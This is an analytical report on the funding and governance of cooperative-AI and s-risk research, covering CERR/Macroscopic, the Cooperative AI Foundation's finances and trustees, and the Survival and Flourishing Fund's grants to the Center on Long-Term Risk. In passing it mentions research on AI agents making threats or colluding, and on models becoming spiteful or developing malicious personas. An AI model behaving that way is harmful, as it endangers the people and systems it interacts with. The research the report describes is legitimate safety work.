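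Still, the experiments on surrogate goals suggest that the narrower topics need their own funding. CLR funded one author's work on the paper and paid the computing costs not covered by credits from OpenAI and free model access from Anthropic. Oesterheld had a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from AI and other technologies. The paper doesn't mention CAIF, though another author, Vincent Conitzer, leads a laboratory that CAIF and CERR had both funded.

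### Suffering without conflict

In the opening example of an s-risk, companies run billions of distressed computer programs because the programs are cheap. Nobody has made any threats, and the companies may be cooperating well. "Joint welfare" covers only those whose interests somebody represents, so a peaceful agreement between powerful AI systems could still be terrible for animals or digital minds that aren't party to it.

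Malevolence could also cause extreme suffering. A surrogate goal can deflect a blackmailer, who hurts people only to get something else, but not a sadist, who wants them to suffer. Extreme suffering might also happen by accident, for instance if developers gave an AI system goals that were nearly right but wrong in some disastrous detail.

When EAF published the agenda, it listed malevolence, such "near misses" and the rights of digital minds among the topics it considered very important but outside the agenda's scope. It concentrated on conflict because it judged conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected causes. A handful of researchers made that judgement, and others could reasonably have ranked the causes differently.

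CERR's successor, Macroscopic Ventures, also works on malevolence and the welfare of AI systems, so cooperative AI only has to be a good way to reduce the risk from conflict. The objection is then about how much of the money cooperative AI should get.

### How people with different values can agree

In 2019, Open Philanthropy encouraged EAF to emphasise shared objectives, and preventing a war between AI systems is one. A company that sells AI agents may back the same research simply because it wants customers to trust its agents. These funders can pay for the same laboratory without settling their philosophical differences.

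Their agreement has limits, as two imaginary projects show. Project A makes it easier for AI agents to trade, which adds 100 units of happiness but also makes threats more credible and adds 10 units of suffering. Project B develops surrogate goals and prevents 10 units of suffering without changing anything else. A classical utilitarian values A at 100 − 10 = 90 and B at 10. She likes both but would fund A first. A donor who gives suffering 20 times as much weight values A at 100 − 200 = −100 and B at 200, so he would fund B and oppose A.

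Both donors support cooperative AI. But if the classical utilitarian has most of the money, projects like B will have to wait, and a suffering-focused donor who wants them soon will probably have to pay for them himself.

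## What did the $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation buy?

By the end of 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had received between $8 million and $9 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). CAIF had spent or promised a little over $5 million, mostly on university research. The money arrived in instalments, so it was not strictly an endowment. CERR, under its later names, supplied about 99% of CAIF's income in 2023 and 2024, and someone from CERR has sat on CAIF's board from the beginning.

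### The announcement

*Nature* published the commentary that announced CAIF on 4 May 2021. Three of its six authors, Allan Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, were prospective trustees of the new charity, and a fourth, Thore Graepel, joined the board in 2025. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, the six argued for building AI systems that help people and machines act together for mutual benefit, rather than systems that act alone. They also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, economists and others who study cooperation, according to the University of Waterloo, where co-author Kate Larson is a professor.

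The other two prospective trustees, CERR's president Ruairí Donnelly and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not written the commentary.

In its three-sentence funder's statement on an early website of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), CERR confirmed the $15 million, described itself as a Swiss nonprofit concerned with "the quality of life of future generations", and endorsed CAIF's mission. Preventing extreme suffering would improve that quality of life, but so would curing a disease, and CERR didn't explain which it had in mind. CAIF's legal purposes don't mention suffering either. The Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists them as advancing education and research, and protecting public health and safety.

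The omission may have been deliberate. Jonas Vollmer, a member of CERR's board, had co-written the 2019 guidelines that advised people to say less about how bad the future could be. But a neutral mission was also the obvious choice for a charity that wanted to attract ordinary computer scientists, and the academics on its board had their own reasons for caring about cooperation. In its annual reports, CAIF comes closest to CERR's main worry when it says it hopes to avoid "the worst cooperation failures involving AI". That phrase is broad enough for a donor worried about s-risks to read it as threats of torture and for a trustee to read it as a financial crash caused by trading programs.

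### Was the $15 million an endowment?

The company behind the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) was formed on 30 June 2021 and became a registered charity in December 2022. The figures below come from CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the years ended 31 December 2023 and 2024.

| Period | Total income | Income from CERR under its later names | Spending | Reserves at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
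| July–December 2022 | £2,423,943 | Probably £2,423,939 | £91,509 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £1,948,409 | £2,345,257 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | $3.0 million (about £2.36 million) | £1,731,887 | £2,720,897 |

The accounts do not name the 2022 donor, but it was almost certainly CERR, by then called Polaris Ventures, because CAIF had no other known funder of that size. The first row covers only six months. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* gives just the period's end date, so a reader could easily mistake the £91,509 for a full year's spending.

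CAIF kept its reserves in cash instead of investing them to live off the returns. The Charity Commission's figures show no endowment income in any of the three periods. CAIF also earned almost no interest, which is odd for a charity that held £3.6 million at the start of 2024. At 4%, that sum would have earned £144,000 in a year, more than a third of CAIF's staff costs.

At the end of 2022, CAIF was still waiting for £2.26 million of the £2.42 million it had recorded as income. FTX's bankruptcy had frozen part of Polaris's money a few weeks earlier, which made it harder for Polaris to keep its commitment. Polaris evidently paid, since a year later the debt was gone from CAIF's books and CAIF's cash had risen from £0.2 million to £3.6 million.

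The accounts also suggest that Polaris did not give CAIF an unconditional right to several years of funding. CAIF's policy is to record a grant as income once it is entitled to the money and can expect to receive it, even if the money has not arrived, so it would normally have recorded all of such a grant at once. In both 2023 and 2024, it recorded only that year's instalment. Later instalments therefore probably depended on something, which could have been a new decision by the funder or merely the start of a new year.

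### How much has CAIF received?

CAIF's report for 2023 describes a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris, and its report for 2024 describes one of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies. CAIF's records for 2023 list a $500,000 grant as £392,695, or about $1.27 to the pound, and at that rate £8.95 million is $11.4 million.

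At the exchange rates of the time, CAIF's grant income was roughly:

$2.9 million (late 2022) + $2.4 million (2023) + $3.0 million (2024) = $8.3 million

CAIF must also have received some money before July 2022, because by then it had £126,704 in reserve and had announced grants to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford. Half a million dollars would roughly cover the reserve and what it seems to have paid on those grants.

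The accounts do not explain how the $11.4 million relates to the original $15 million. If the four years run from 2023 to 2026, it is probably the unpaid part:

$15.0 million − $11.4 million = $3.6 million

CAIF would then have received $3.6 million before 2023, which is close to the $2.9 million from late 2022 plus about half a million from earlier. About $9 million of the $15 million would have arrived by the end of 2024, with the last instalment due in 2026. If the four years started in 2022 instead, the last instalment was due in 2025, and CAIF would have received only about $12 million in total. The later dates are the better guess because the payments then add up to nearly $15 million.

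CAIF's accounts up to the end of 2024 mention no renewal or increase. In 2021 CAIF called the $15 million an "initial" commitment, which suggested that more might follow. Its website later dropped that word but kept the figure. The page may simply have been out of date, since in May 2026 it still called the charity "new" and contained placeholder text in Latin. In September 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the UK's AI Security Institute, would become chief executive that October. CAIF therefore presumably expects to have money after 2026, but the announcement doesn't mention a funder.

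### What CAIF spent the money on

Between July 2022 and December 2024, CAIF recorded spending of £4.17 million (about $5.2 million), a little over a third of the $15 million.

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants and PhD fellowships | £2,852,565 | 68% |
| Staff | £588,215 | 14% |
| Events | £399,866 | 10% |
| Everything else | £328,007 | 8% |

CAIF counts most grants as spending when it offers them, so some of the £2.85 million was probably still in its bank account at the end of 2024.

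Grantmaking started slowly. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) told researchers in an early notice, *Announcements*, that it could not yet take applications, except perhaps for small and urgent grants. It awarded only £12,750 in the second half of 2022. In 2023 it awarded £1.81 million, well above its target of $1.18 million. Most of this went to large American universities.

In 2024 CAIF had more money than projects it wanted to fund. It received just over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, worth a combined £657,000, while two others were awaiting revision. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research that year, but recorded only £1.03 million, including fellowships. It had £2.7 million in reserve and could have afforded the difference, so an extra million dollars would probably have done little for the field that year. The EAF Fund had a similar problem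 in 2019. CAIF responded by making its guidelines more specific, asking only the best applicants for a full proposal and opening a separate track for people early in their careers.

CAIF found it easier to spend money on people who were new to the subject. It received 150 applications for its first PhD fellowships and chose 16 fellows, eight of them with full funding. Its summer school in Santa Cruz, California, had 46 attendees, mostly new or prospective doctoral students. Another event, a retreat in the same town, had 38 senior researchers. CAIF also ran a contest for AI agents based on language models. The 197 participants made 878 submissions, of which only 15 beat the best baseline agent.

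It's hard to tell how much good this did. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) reports that 74% of the summer school's attendees felt more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. But they were already interested enough to travel there, and motivation can fade. Tilli acknowledges that many funded projects were unfinished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects.

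### The $3.5 million for Carnegie Mellon

In September 2021, according to the EA Forum, CERR committed another $3 million, this time directly to Carnegie Mellon University. The money was for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), a new laboratory under Vincent Conitzer. CAIF added $500,000, its first major grant.

Conitzer was an established computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* reports that Duke University promoted him directly from assistant to full professor in 2011. He told Carnegie Mellon that independent AI systems did not yet deal with each other in many situations, but that he expected many more. FOCAL's task was to develop a version of game theory suited to such systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation dates its own grant to 2021–2025 and describes the lab's research as a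 way to learn how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure" between AI systems. The lab also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

CERR told the university that AI would play a growing role in society and that cooperative intelligence should be an important part of AI systems, again without mentioning suffering.

CAIF's accounts for 2023 list £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon, or about $393,000 at the exchange rate CAIF used for other grants that year. This was probably most of the $500,000, with the rest recorded before July 2022. The $3 million never passed through CAIF, so it isn't in CAIF's accounts. It is called a gift by the university and a commitment on the EA Forum, but neither source gives a payment schedule.

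All $3.5 million seems to have ultimately come from CERR, since CERR was also funding CAIF. CERR's two commitments therefore add up to $18 million, not $18.5 million.

CERR's direct gift was as large as CAIF's whole income from Macroscopic in 2024, and CAIF's trustees had no formal say over it. CERR could therefore fund this field without CAIF's approval. CAIF also made a smaller grant to the same laboratory, and Donnelly was president of CERR and a founding trustee of CAIF when both decided to support it. The announcements do not show which of them chose the laboratory first or whether Donnelly took part in CAIF's decision. Given Conitzer's record, independent trustees might well have chosen him anyway.

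### Who runs CAIF?

| Trustee | Position elsewhere | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind; Centre for the Governance of AI | Since 2021; chair until May 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Johns Hopkins University | Since 2021; chair since May 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | From 2021; off the register by May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2021 to March 2025 |
| Ruairí Donnelly | Macroscopic Ventures | 2021 to 6 June 2025 |
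| Audrey Tang | Cyber ambassador of Taiwan | Since May 2025 |
| Jesse Clifton | Macroscopic Ventures | Since 6 June 2025 |
| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind; University College London | Since October 2025 |

Open Charities, a website that republishes the charity register, listed five trustees in May 2026: Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton. CAIF's own page still included Horvitz, but the register is more likely to be right.

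Clifton joined on the day Donnelly left. He had written the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on conflict between AI systems, and a 2022 Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) seminar list includes both the centre and CAIF among his affiliations. He is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. The timing suggests that everyone expected Macroscopic to keep a seat, though no published document reserves one for the funder.

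The board sets CAIF's strategy, appoints the executives and approves any spending above £200,000. A committee that includes outside advisers recommends which grants to make. According to the report for 2023, the trustees made the final decision only on grants above £200,000, and the executives decided the rest. A year later the threshold was £50,000, so the trustees now decide on most university research grants. Each trustee, including the funder's representative, therefore has a vote on more of these grants.

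The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest but doesn't include its text. In both 2023 and 2024 CAIF declared that it had no transactions with related parties, although nearly all its money came from an organisation whose president sat on CAIF's board. The declaration may be correct, because British accounting rules don't treat two organisations as related merely because they share a director. But it doesn't disclose the connection.

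CAIF also admitted in both reports that it had no process for inducting or training trustees. It planned to have one ready before new trustees started.

### Reasons for concern

CAIF's dependence on one funder is a bigger problem than the funder's seat on the board. The other trustees could outvote Donnelly, but they all knew who was paying. If Macroscopic had stopped giving at the end of 2024, CAIF's reserves would have lasted about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. That is a decent amount, but not enough to confidently start a new round of long research grants. Paying in instalments adds to the pressure, because a board that expects another $3 million next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the funder this year.

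Anthropic (2021) announced CERR's first investment in the company 24 days after the *Nature* commentary. For almost four years, Amodei helped run a charity alongside Donnelly, the president of one of Anthropic's investors. That gave Amodei a reason to keep Donnelly happy and Donnelly a reason to protect Anthropic, at least while CERR kept the shares.

Three of CAIF's five trustees, Amodei, Dafoe and Horvitz, worked for companies that make general-purpose AI models. This could have affected CAIF's policy work more than its grants. In 2024 CAIF took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for the makers of such models. The three trustees could have wanted milder rules, and asking for them through a charity devoted to cooperation would have seemed respectable.

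Finally, well-known trustees tend to be busy. Amodei was running one of the fastest-growing AI companies in the world. CAIF planned to bring its board together in person in 2025 to work on strategy. Busy trustees may leave much of the thinking to the staff, or to the trustee with the most time and the most at stake. At CAIF, that could well have been the funder's trustee.

### Reasons to think the trustees were independent

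CERR had one vote out of five. Hadfield, Horvitz and Dafoe didn't depend on its money for their careers, and Dafoe and Horvitz worked for companies far richer than CERR. All three had also publicly endorsed a view of cooperative AI broader than CERR's interest in conflict and threats. If CERR had wanted an obedient board, it could have chosen less prominent people or made the grants itself.

CAIF's accounts show that all the money it received from July 2022 to the end of 2024 was unrestricted, so the funder had not legally reserved any of it for s-risks or another topic. The recipients listed for 2023 and 2024 include neither the Center on Long-Term Risk nor the Effective Altruism Foundation. Most of the grant money went to universities such as Stanford, Harvard and Michigan. In the EAF Fund's first round, by contrast, nearly half of the money went to recipients with past ties to the Effective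 Altruism Foundation.

There is no sign that the trustees profited, either. They received no pay or expenses in those two years, and Anthropic was not among the recipients. CAIF's contribution to the European code also counts against the suspicion about AI companies. CAIF asked the drafters to add risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and a company trying to weaken the rules would be unlikely to ask for a longer list of risks. CAIF reports that the drafters adopted most of its additions.

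CAIF's advisers are a smaller worry. Three of the seven on its website, Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have led projects that CAIF funded. But CAIF had made those awards by 2023, and it didn't plan to give its first advisers an official role until 2024. It would also be hard, in such a small field, to find good advisers who had never received money from the main funder.

The evidence that CERR didn't use CAIF to channel money to its friends is fairly strong. Subtler influence is harder to rule out, such as staff not writing a proposal because they assumed Macroscopic would dislike it. No minutes or voting records are available to settle this.

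The experts also have a conflict of interest. Amodei's departure weakened the link to Anthropic, but Dafoe and Graepel both work for Google DeepMind, which joined CAIF's $10 million funding call in 2026. Of the five trustees on the register that May, those two worked for an AI company, one worked for the main funder, and only Hadfield and Tang worked for neither.

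## What did the Survival and Flourishing Fund and later co-funders add?

Since 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has recommended $3,107,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), more than four-fifths of it in two grants. It has recommended nothing for the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). In 2026 CAIF made its first large joint call for research, offering $10 million together with Schmidt Sciences, Google and a British government agency. Most of these funders have some connection to Anthropic's early investors, so a crash in Anthropic's shares could hurt several of them at once.

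### How SFF turns opinions into sums

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) outlines how software combines the recommenders' marginal utility functions with the donor's. For each charity, a recommender's function is a curve showing how much good the first dollar would do, how fast the value of further dollars falls, and when more money would be useless. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the donor's own curves determine how much money each recommender directs.

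The software then has the recommenders take turns. At each turn, it gives a small amount of one recommender's money to the charity where she thinks it would do the most good, given what that charity has already received.

Suppose two recommenders, Anna and Ben, direct $160,000 each. Anna thinks that the first dollar for an s-risk charity would do 10 units of good and that the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero at $200,000. Her curve for a policy institute starts at 5 and also reaches zero at $200,000. She gives the charity $120,000 and the institute $40,000, because the last dollar then does equal good at both:

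s-risk charity: 10 × (1 − 120/200) = 4

Policy institute: 5 × (1 − 40/200) = 4

Ben thinks the s-risk charity is useless and gives all his money to a vaccine laboratory. The charity still gets its $120,000. If Ben instead shared Anna's view of the charity, and rated the laboratory as she rates the institute, the charity would get $144,000. A second strong supporter adds much less than the first, in this case only $24,000, because each recommender takes the other's money into account.

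The simulated recommender, which uses everyone's average curve, partly offsets this. It can help a charity that many recommenders like moderately and nobody loves.

### The grants to CLR

The table compares CLR's grants with the size of each round. The totals for 2021 and 2023 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 total is the sum of the grants on the fund's list as of November 2026. The totals for 2025 and 2026 include matching pledges.

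| Round | Donor | Recommended for CLR | Whole round | CLR's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,218,000 | $9.6 million | 12.7% |
| First half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,327,000 | $21.0 million | 6.3% |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $200,000 | $34.3 million | 0.6% |
| 2026 | Jaan Tallinn | $207,000 | About $63 million from both donors | 0.6% with Moskovitz's grant |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $155,000 | | |

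Tallinn's grant barely changed between 2025 and 2026, so nearly all of the increase came from Moskovitz. The $155,000 he gave is his first documented funding for CLR's work since Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant. CLR is very unlikely to have expected it, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published rules for applicants named only Tallinn as the funder.

CLR received nothing in either round of 2022, in the second half of 2023 or in 2024. It also received nothing in the rounds before late 2021, when it was still part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF).

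### Why did the grants shrink?

SFF wasn't short of money in 2025. About $29 million of that year's funding went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the EA Forum. The whole 2021 round was a third of that size, yet it gave CLR six times as much as CLR received in 2025.

SFF publishes the size of its grants but not the reasons for them, though the 2025 announcement breaks the sums down by panel. The six recommenders on the Main Track gave CLR nothing, and neither did the three on the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help disadvantaged people. The Freedom Track, which is concerned with AI concentrating authority in too few hands, gave $83,000, or 0.6% of its money. The simulated recommender gave the other $117,000, or 3.3% of its money. CLR may therefore have been a charity that several people rated fairly well but few ranked near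 the top. The recommenders on the other two panels may have found better uses for their money or seen that others were already funding CLR, so their giving nothing doesn't prove that any of them thought its work useless.

A larger budget at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would probably not have changed much for CLR. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF simulated what would have happened with another $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, would have received up to $1.21 million more. CLR isn't on the list of organizations that would have received more, though it might have gained a sum too small for SFF to include.

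The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also had a difficult year. Its executive director, Jesse Clifton, stepped down in January 2025, and one of his two successors, Mia Taylor, left in August. CLR says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that staff departures had forced it to cut back on building a community of people interested in s-risks. A smaller team has less use for another million dollars, and evaluators may hesitate when they don't know who will run a charity next year.

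Some evaluators may also have doubted the cause. One recommender in the late 2021 round liked the detail of CLR's plans but was more worried about people's concern with s-risks than about s-risks themselves. He changed his mind because CLR had a reasonable plan for limiting that danger. His doubts resemble those Open Philanthropy expressed in 2019. CLR still received more than a tenth of the round's money, but a panel with more doubters or weaker supporters could easily have given it much less.

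The missing years are harder to interpret because SFF doesn't list unsuccessful applicants. A charity has to apply again for every round, so CLR may not have applied in those years. That is quite plausible for early 2022, since CLR was still waiting for its first SFF grant in December 2021.

CLR got nothing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and $200,000 in 2025. New recommenders join each round, but they don't fully explain the change. The fund lists Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz as Freedom Track recommenders in both years, and that track gave CLR $83,000 in 2025. They may have changed their minds or had more money to direct. The Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million in 2025, compared with the $2–4 million estimated in advance.

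There is slight evidence that someone on the 2025 panels wanted CLR to be considered. Applicants normally need a Speculation Grant, but CLR was one of only six recipients in the announcement without one. SFF lets a recommender add an application directly, though it says this is rare.

### Who else pays for CLR?

The Center on Long-Term Risk names four institutional donors besides its individual supporters: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy, SFF and Community Foundation Ireland. The page listing them doesn't include amounts. Community foundations often manage gifts for private donors, so the money from Community Foundation Ireland may have come from an individual.

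In 2021 SFF and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), now Macroscopic, each granted roughly $1.2 million. Together, their grants exceeded CLR's $1.83 million budget for that year by about a third.

A rough estimate is possible for the next four years. The SFF grants of 2021, 2023 and 2025 mostly paid for work from 2022 to 2025, because the first of them arrived so late:

($1,218,000 + $1,327,000 + $200,000) ÷ 4 = about $686,000 a year

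SFF covered about 38% of CLR's costs if CLR spent as much each year as it had budgeted for 2021, and 75% if it spent half as much. The true share is probably between the two, with Macroscopic, individuals, other donors and savings covering the remaining quarter to three-fifths. Macroscopic was probably the largest of these sources, given what it had paid by 2021, but any figure for individuals would be a guess. In 2026 SFF's $362,000 would cover 20% of a budget the size of the 2021 one, or 40% of a budget half that size.

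CLR's donors are also connected to one another. CAIF and the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, gave grants for CLR's research on whether training AI systems on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss makes them spiteful in other situations. Nearly all of CAIF's money has come from Macroscopic, and SFF recommended $175,000 for the Foresight Institute in 2025, so part of the support from these two newer funders may have come from CLR's existing donors. CAIF's accounts for 2023 and 2024 list no grant to CLR, so its grant for this research was presumably either more recent or made to an individual researcher.

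SFF's support mattered most in 2023. CLR had cut its budget sharply that year because of what it called a "funding shortfall". CLR doesn't attribute the shortfall to any particular donor on its transparency page, but CERR, by then called Polaris Ventures, had lost most of its wealth. SFF then recommended $1,327,000, its largest grant to CLR. Without that grant, CLR would probably have had to cut more or use up its reserves.

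At the end of 2025, CLR asked donors for $400,000. It wanted to hire one to three researchers to study how AI models develop malicious "personas", another researcher for more theoretical work, and a community coordinator. It also wanted money for computing and for keeping 12 months of reserves. It is unclear how much the appeal raised. SFF's 2026 recommendations come to nine-tenths of the target, but CLR may have counted them separately, and SFF doesn't guarantee that every recommendation will be paid.

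### Who else pays for cooperative AI?

CAIF may be absent from SFF's list because it never applied, rather than because SFF rejected it. In 2024 CAIF had more money than projects it wanted to fund, so a recommender who knew this would have had little reason to recommend giving it more.

Since 2019, SFF has recommended about $460,000, including a small matching pledge, for a related project called Modeling Cooperation. In the 2026 round, Tallinn's share of the project's grant was $2,000 and Moskovitz's was $106,000, presumably because the two donors trust different recommenders.

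Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has made no known grant to CAIF. CAIF's accounts almost rule out a grant in 2023 or 2024. In 2023, for example, its income from sources other than Polaris was about £22,000. A later grant is possible, since Coefficient's public database has gaps, but nothing suggests Coefficient has become a regular funder.

Researchers can also get funding for cooperative AI without going through CAIF. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a University of Toronto project on "sanctioning", or how AI agents might keep order by punishing one another. Leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up the fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. Most of the other projects listed deal with single models and the harm people could do with them, so cooperation is a small part of the fund's work.

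### The $10 million call of 2026

The largest addition so far is the joint funding call that CAIF announced in 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports it. The call's total funding is nearly three times what CAIF recorded in research grants and fellowships between July 2022 and the end of 2024.

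The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets out the terms:

| | Smaller grants | Larger grants |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $300,000 | $300,000 to $1 million |
| Length | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
| Number if the whole fund went on the maximum | 33 | 10 |

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, manages the call. Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners planned to tell applicants their decisions in the autumn. It isn't yet clear who has won grants.

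The partners expect companies to have commercial reasons to solve some of the problems between agents with different owners, and want to pay for research on the rest. Three of the partners' publications inspired the call. Google DeepMind's is about very capable AI emerging from a network of weaker systems, ARIA's is about infrastructure that lets agents make secure contracts without a middleman, and CAIF's is about dangers such as collusion and conflict. A donor who worries about s-risks would care most about the dangers in CAIF's publication, but a good project on market crashes or computer security could win the same grant.

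The partners announced the total but not how much each would pay. The split affects how much new money the call brings, because any contribution from CAIF would ultimately come from Macroscopic. If all five bodies paid equal shares, the other four would provide $8 million. If CAIF contributed only advice and staff time, they would provide the full $10 million. CAIF was receiving about $3 million a year from Macroscopic at the end of 2024, so it could hardly have paid for most of the fund in addition to its usual grants.

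### One company behind many donors

Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first funding round alongside Tallinn and CERR, according to the EA Forum. Tallinn also took part in the second round, and Google later invested $300 million. Of the five bodies behind the $10 million call, ARIA is the only one without an obvious link to an Anthropic investor.

Such links make it more likely that several donors will run short of money at the same time. Suppose a charity has two donors, each with a 10% chance of stopping in any given year. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If both would stop whenever the same company's shares crashed, and only then, the chance is 10%.

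The real donors fall between these extremes. Tallinn was already rich from Skype and Moskovitz from Facebook long before they invested in Anthropic, and Moskovitz also co-founded the software company Asana, according to Open Philanthropy's short biography, *Dustin Moskovitz*. Both men could lose everything they put into Anthropic and remain rich. Macroscopic is more exposed if it still holds its shares, because it had already lost much of its first fortune.

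The 2022 crash showed that a downturn doesn't always hurt all the donors. CERR's assets collapsed, but SFF's rounds distributed $19.4 million in 2021, $18.1 million in 2022 and about $42 million in 2023, including $9.6 million organised by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. However, that crisis began in cryptocurrency, and a crash in AI shares might affect the donors differently.

AI shares now matter far more to these donors than they did then. In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's shares were trading publicly, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) linked the next wave of AI safety money to two stock market listings and estimated it at $40 billion a year. One year of that funding would be about ten times the total Open Philanthropy directed between 2014 and 2025. Even if the estimate is much too high, charities in this field may soon be planning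 their budgets around a few companies' share prices.

SFF has also become less separate from Coefficient Giving since Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient, began contributing to SFF. He supplied about $29 million of the $63 million on SFF's 2026 list. CLR can still count SFF and Coefficient as two donors, but part of their money now comes from the same fortune.

### What is a second funder worth?

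Two funders can be useful even when they depend on the same fortune, because different people make the decisions. Coefficient's staff choose its grants, whereas Moskovitz's money reached CLR through a panel that changes every year. Clifton and Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic both spent time at CLR, so they know more about it than an outsider could learn from an application, but they would also find it harder to conclude that its work wasn't worth funding.

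Some of SFF's recommenders also had old connections to CLR. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who were both on the Main Track in 2025, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received money from EAF's poker donors and sent people to its 2019 workshop. Their track nevertheless gave CLR nothing. The 2025 result is a useful, though fairly lukewarm, second opinion for a small donor considering a gift to CLR.

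Funders who make decisions separately could still share a bias if they hold the same investment. Macroscopic, Tallinn and Moskovitz might each have a financial reason to hesitate before funding a charity's campaign against Anthropic, so a refusal from all three would be weaker evidence against the campaign than it seemed.

The funding also helps organizations survive, and CLR's experience in 2023 is the best example. But SFF is an unreliable source of emergency funding. A round takes six to eight months, past support doesn't guarantee another grant, and CLR's grants have ranged from nothing to $1.3 million. Speculation Grants usually arrive within a month, but those in the 2025 announcement ranged from $10,000 to $520,000, and most were at the lower end. CLR's target of 12 months of reserves makes sense because it would last through one full application round.

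CAIF has no comparable safety net. The $10 million is for researchers, and none of the published terms provide for CAIF's own salaries or events. Macroscopic is also putting money into other work. In autumn 2026 it joined the Astralis Foundation in a call of about the same size, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. If Macroscopic stopped funding CAIF, CAIF might have to close once its reserves ran out. Some of the researchers it supports could by then apply to Schmidt Sciences, ARIA or Google instead, if those funders were still interested in the subject.

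## Did the donors shape the research?

The donors mostly expanded work that other people had started. Computer scientists had studied groups of interacting agents for decades, and Allan Dafoe and his co-authors had a draft of their paper on cooperative AI a few weeks before the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) entered the commercial register. But staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised CERR on its largest commitments and helped set up the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), so people worried about s-risks had real influence over where the new money went. Only about 8% of the money in CAIF's published grants clearly went to the topics closest to their concerns.

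### Three explanations

A professor might publish a paper on AI agents that make threats and thank a foundation for paying her student. The foundation may have persuaded her to take up the subject. Her group may already have been working on it, in which case the money only paid for an extra student. Or she may have chosen the subject herself and convinced the foundation that it mattered. Her acknowledgments would be the same in all three cases, but the wider record should differ.

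| Explanation | Dates | People | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors created the niche | Little relevant work before their money | Donors' associates found the organisations and recruit researchers | Grants follow the s-risk agenda |
| Donors enlarged work already under way | Work comes first and grows faster after the money | Established researchers hire more students and postdocs | Topics change little |
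| Researchers set the direction and donors followed | Researchers publish plans that donors later adopt | Researchers advise the donors or run the new bodies | Grants follow the researchers' plans, even where donors might have chosen differently |

Different explanations may hold for different parts of the field. CLR is also hard to classify, because its staff were researchers with their own agenda but depended on CERR for much of their budget. If CERR took their advice, the donor was following researchers, but only ones from its own circle. So it matters whether academics outside that circle set the direction of the research.

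### What the dates show

Dafoe and colleagues trace research on interacting agents back to the 1970s and 1980s, when it combined game theory with computer simulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers moved on to practical problems such as auctions and disaster response. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued in 1997 that they should also study agents whose interests partly conflict. She later gave a keynote at the first workshop on cooperative AI, according to the programme on an early Cooperative AI Foundation website.

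| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970s–1980s | Early computer simulations of interacting agents |
| 1997 | Kraus argues for research on partly conflicting interests |
| 2016–2018 | Caspar Oesterheld works at CLR's predecessor |
| August 2019 | First draft of the Dafoe paper |
| September 2019 | CERR enters the register in Basel |
| End of 2019 | CLR's research agenda, by CLR's own dating |
| June 2020 | Organisers circulate a plan for a cooperative AI workshop |
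| December 2020 | Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference; Dafoe paper published |
| May 2021 | CERR commits $15 million to CAIF |
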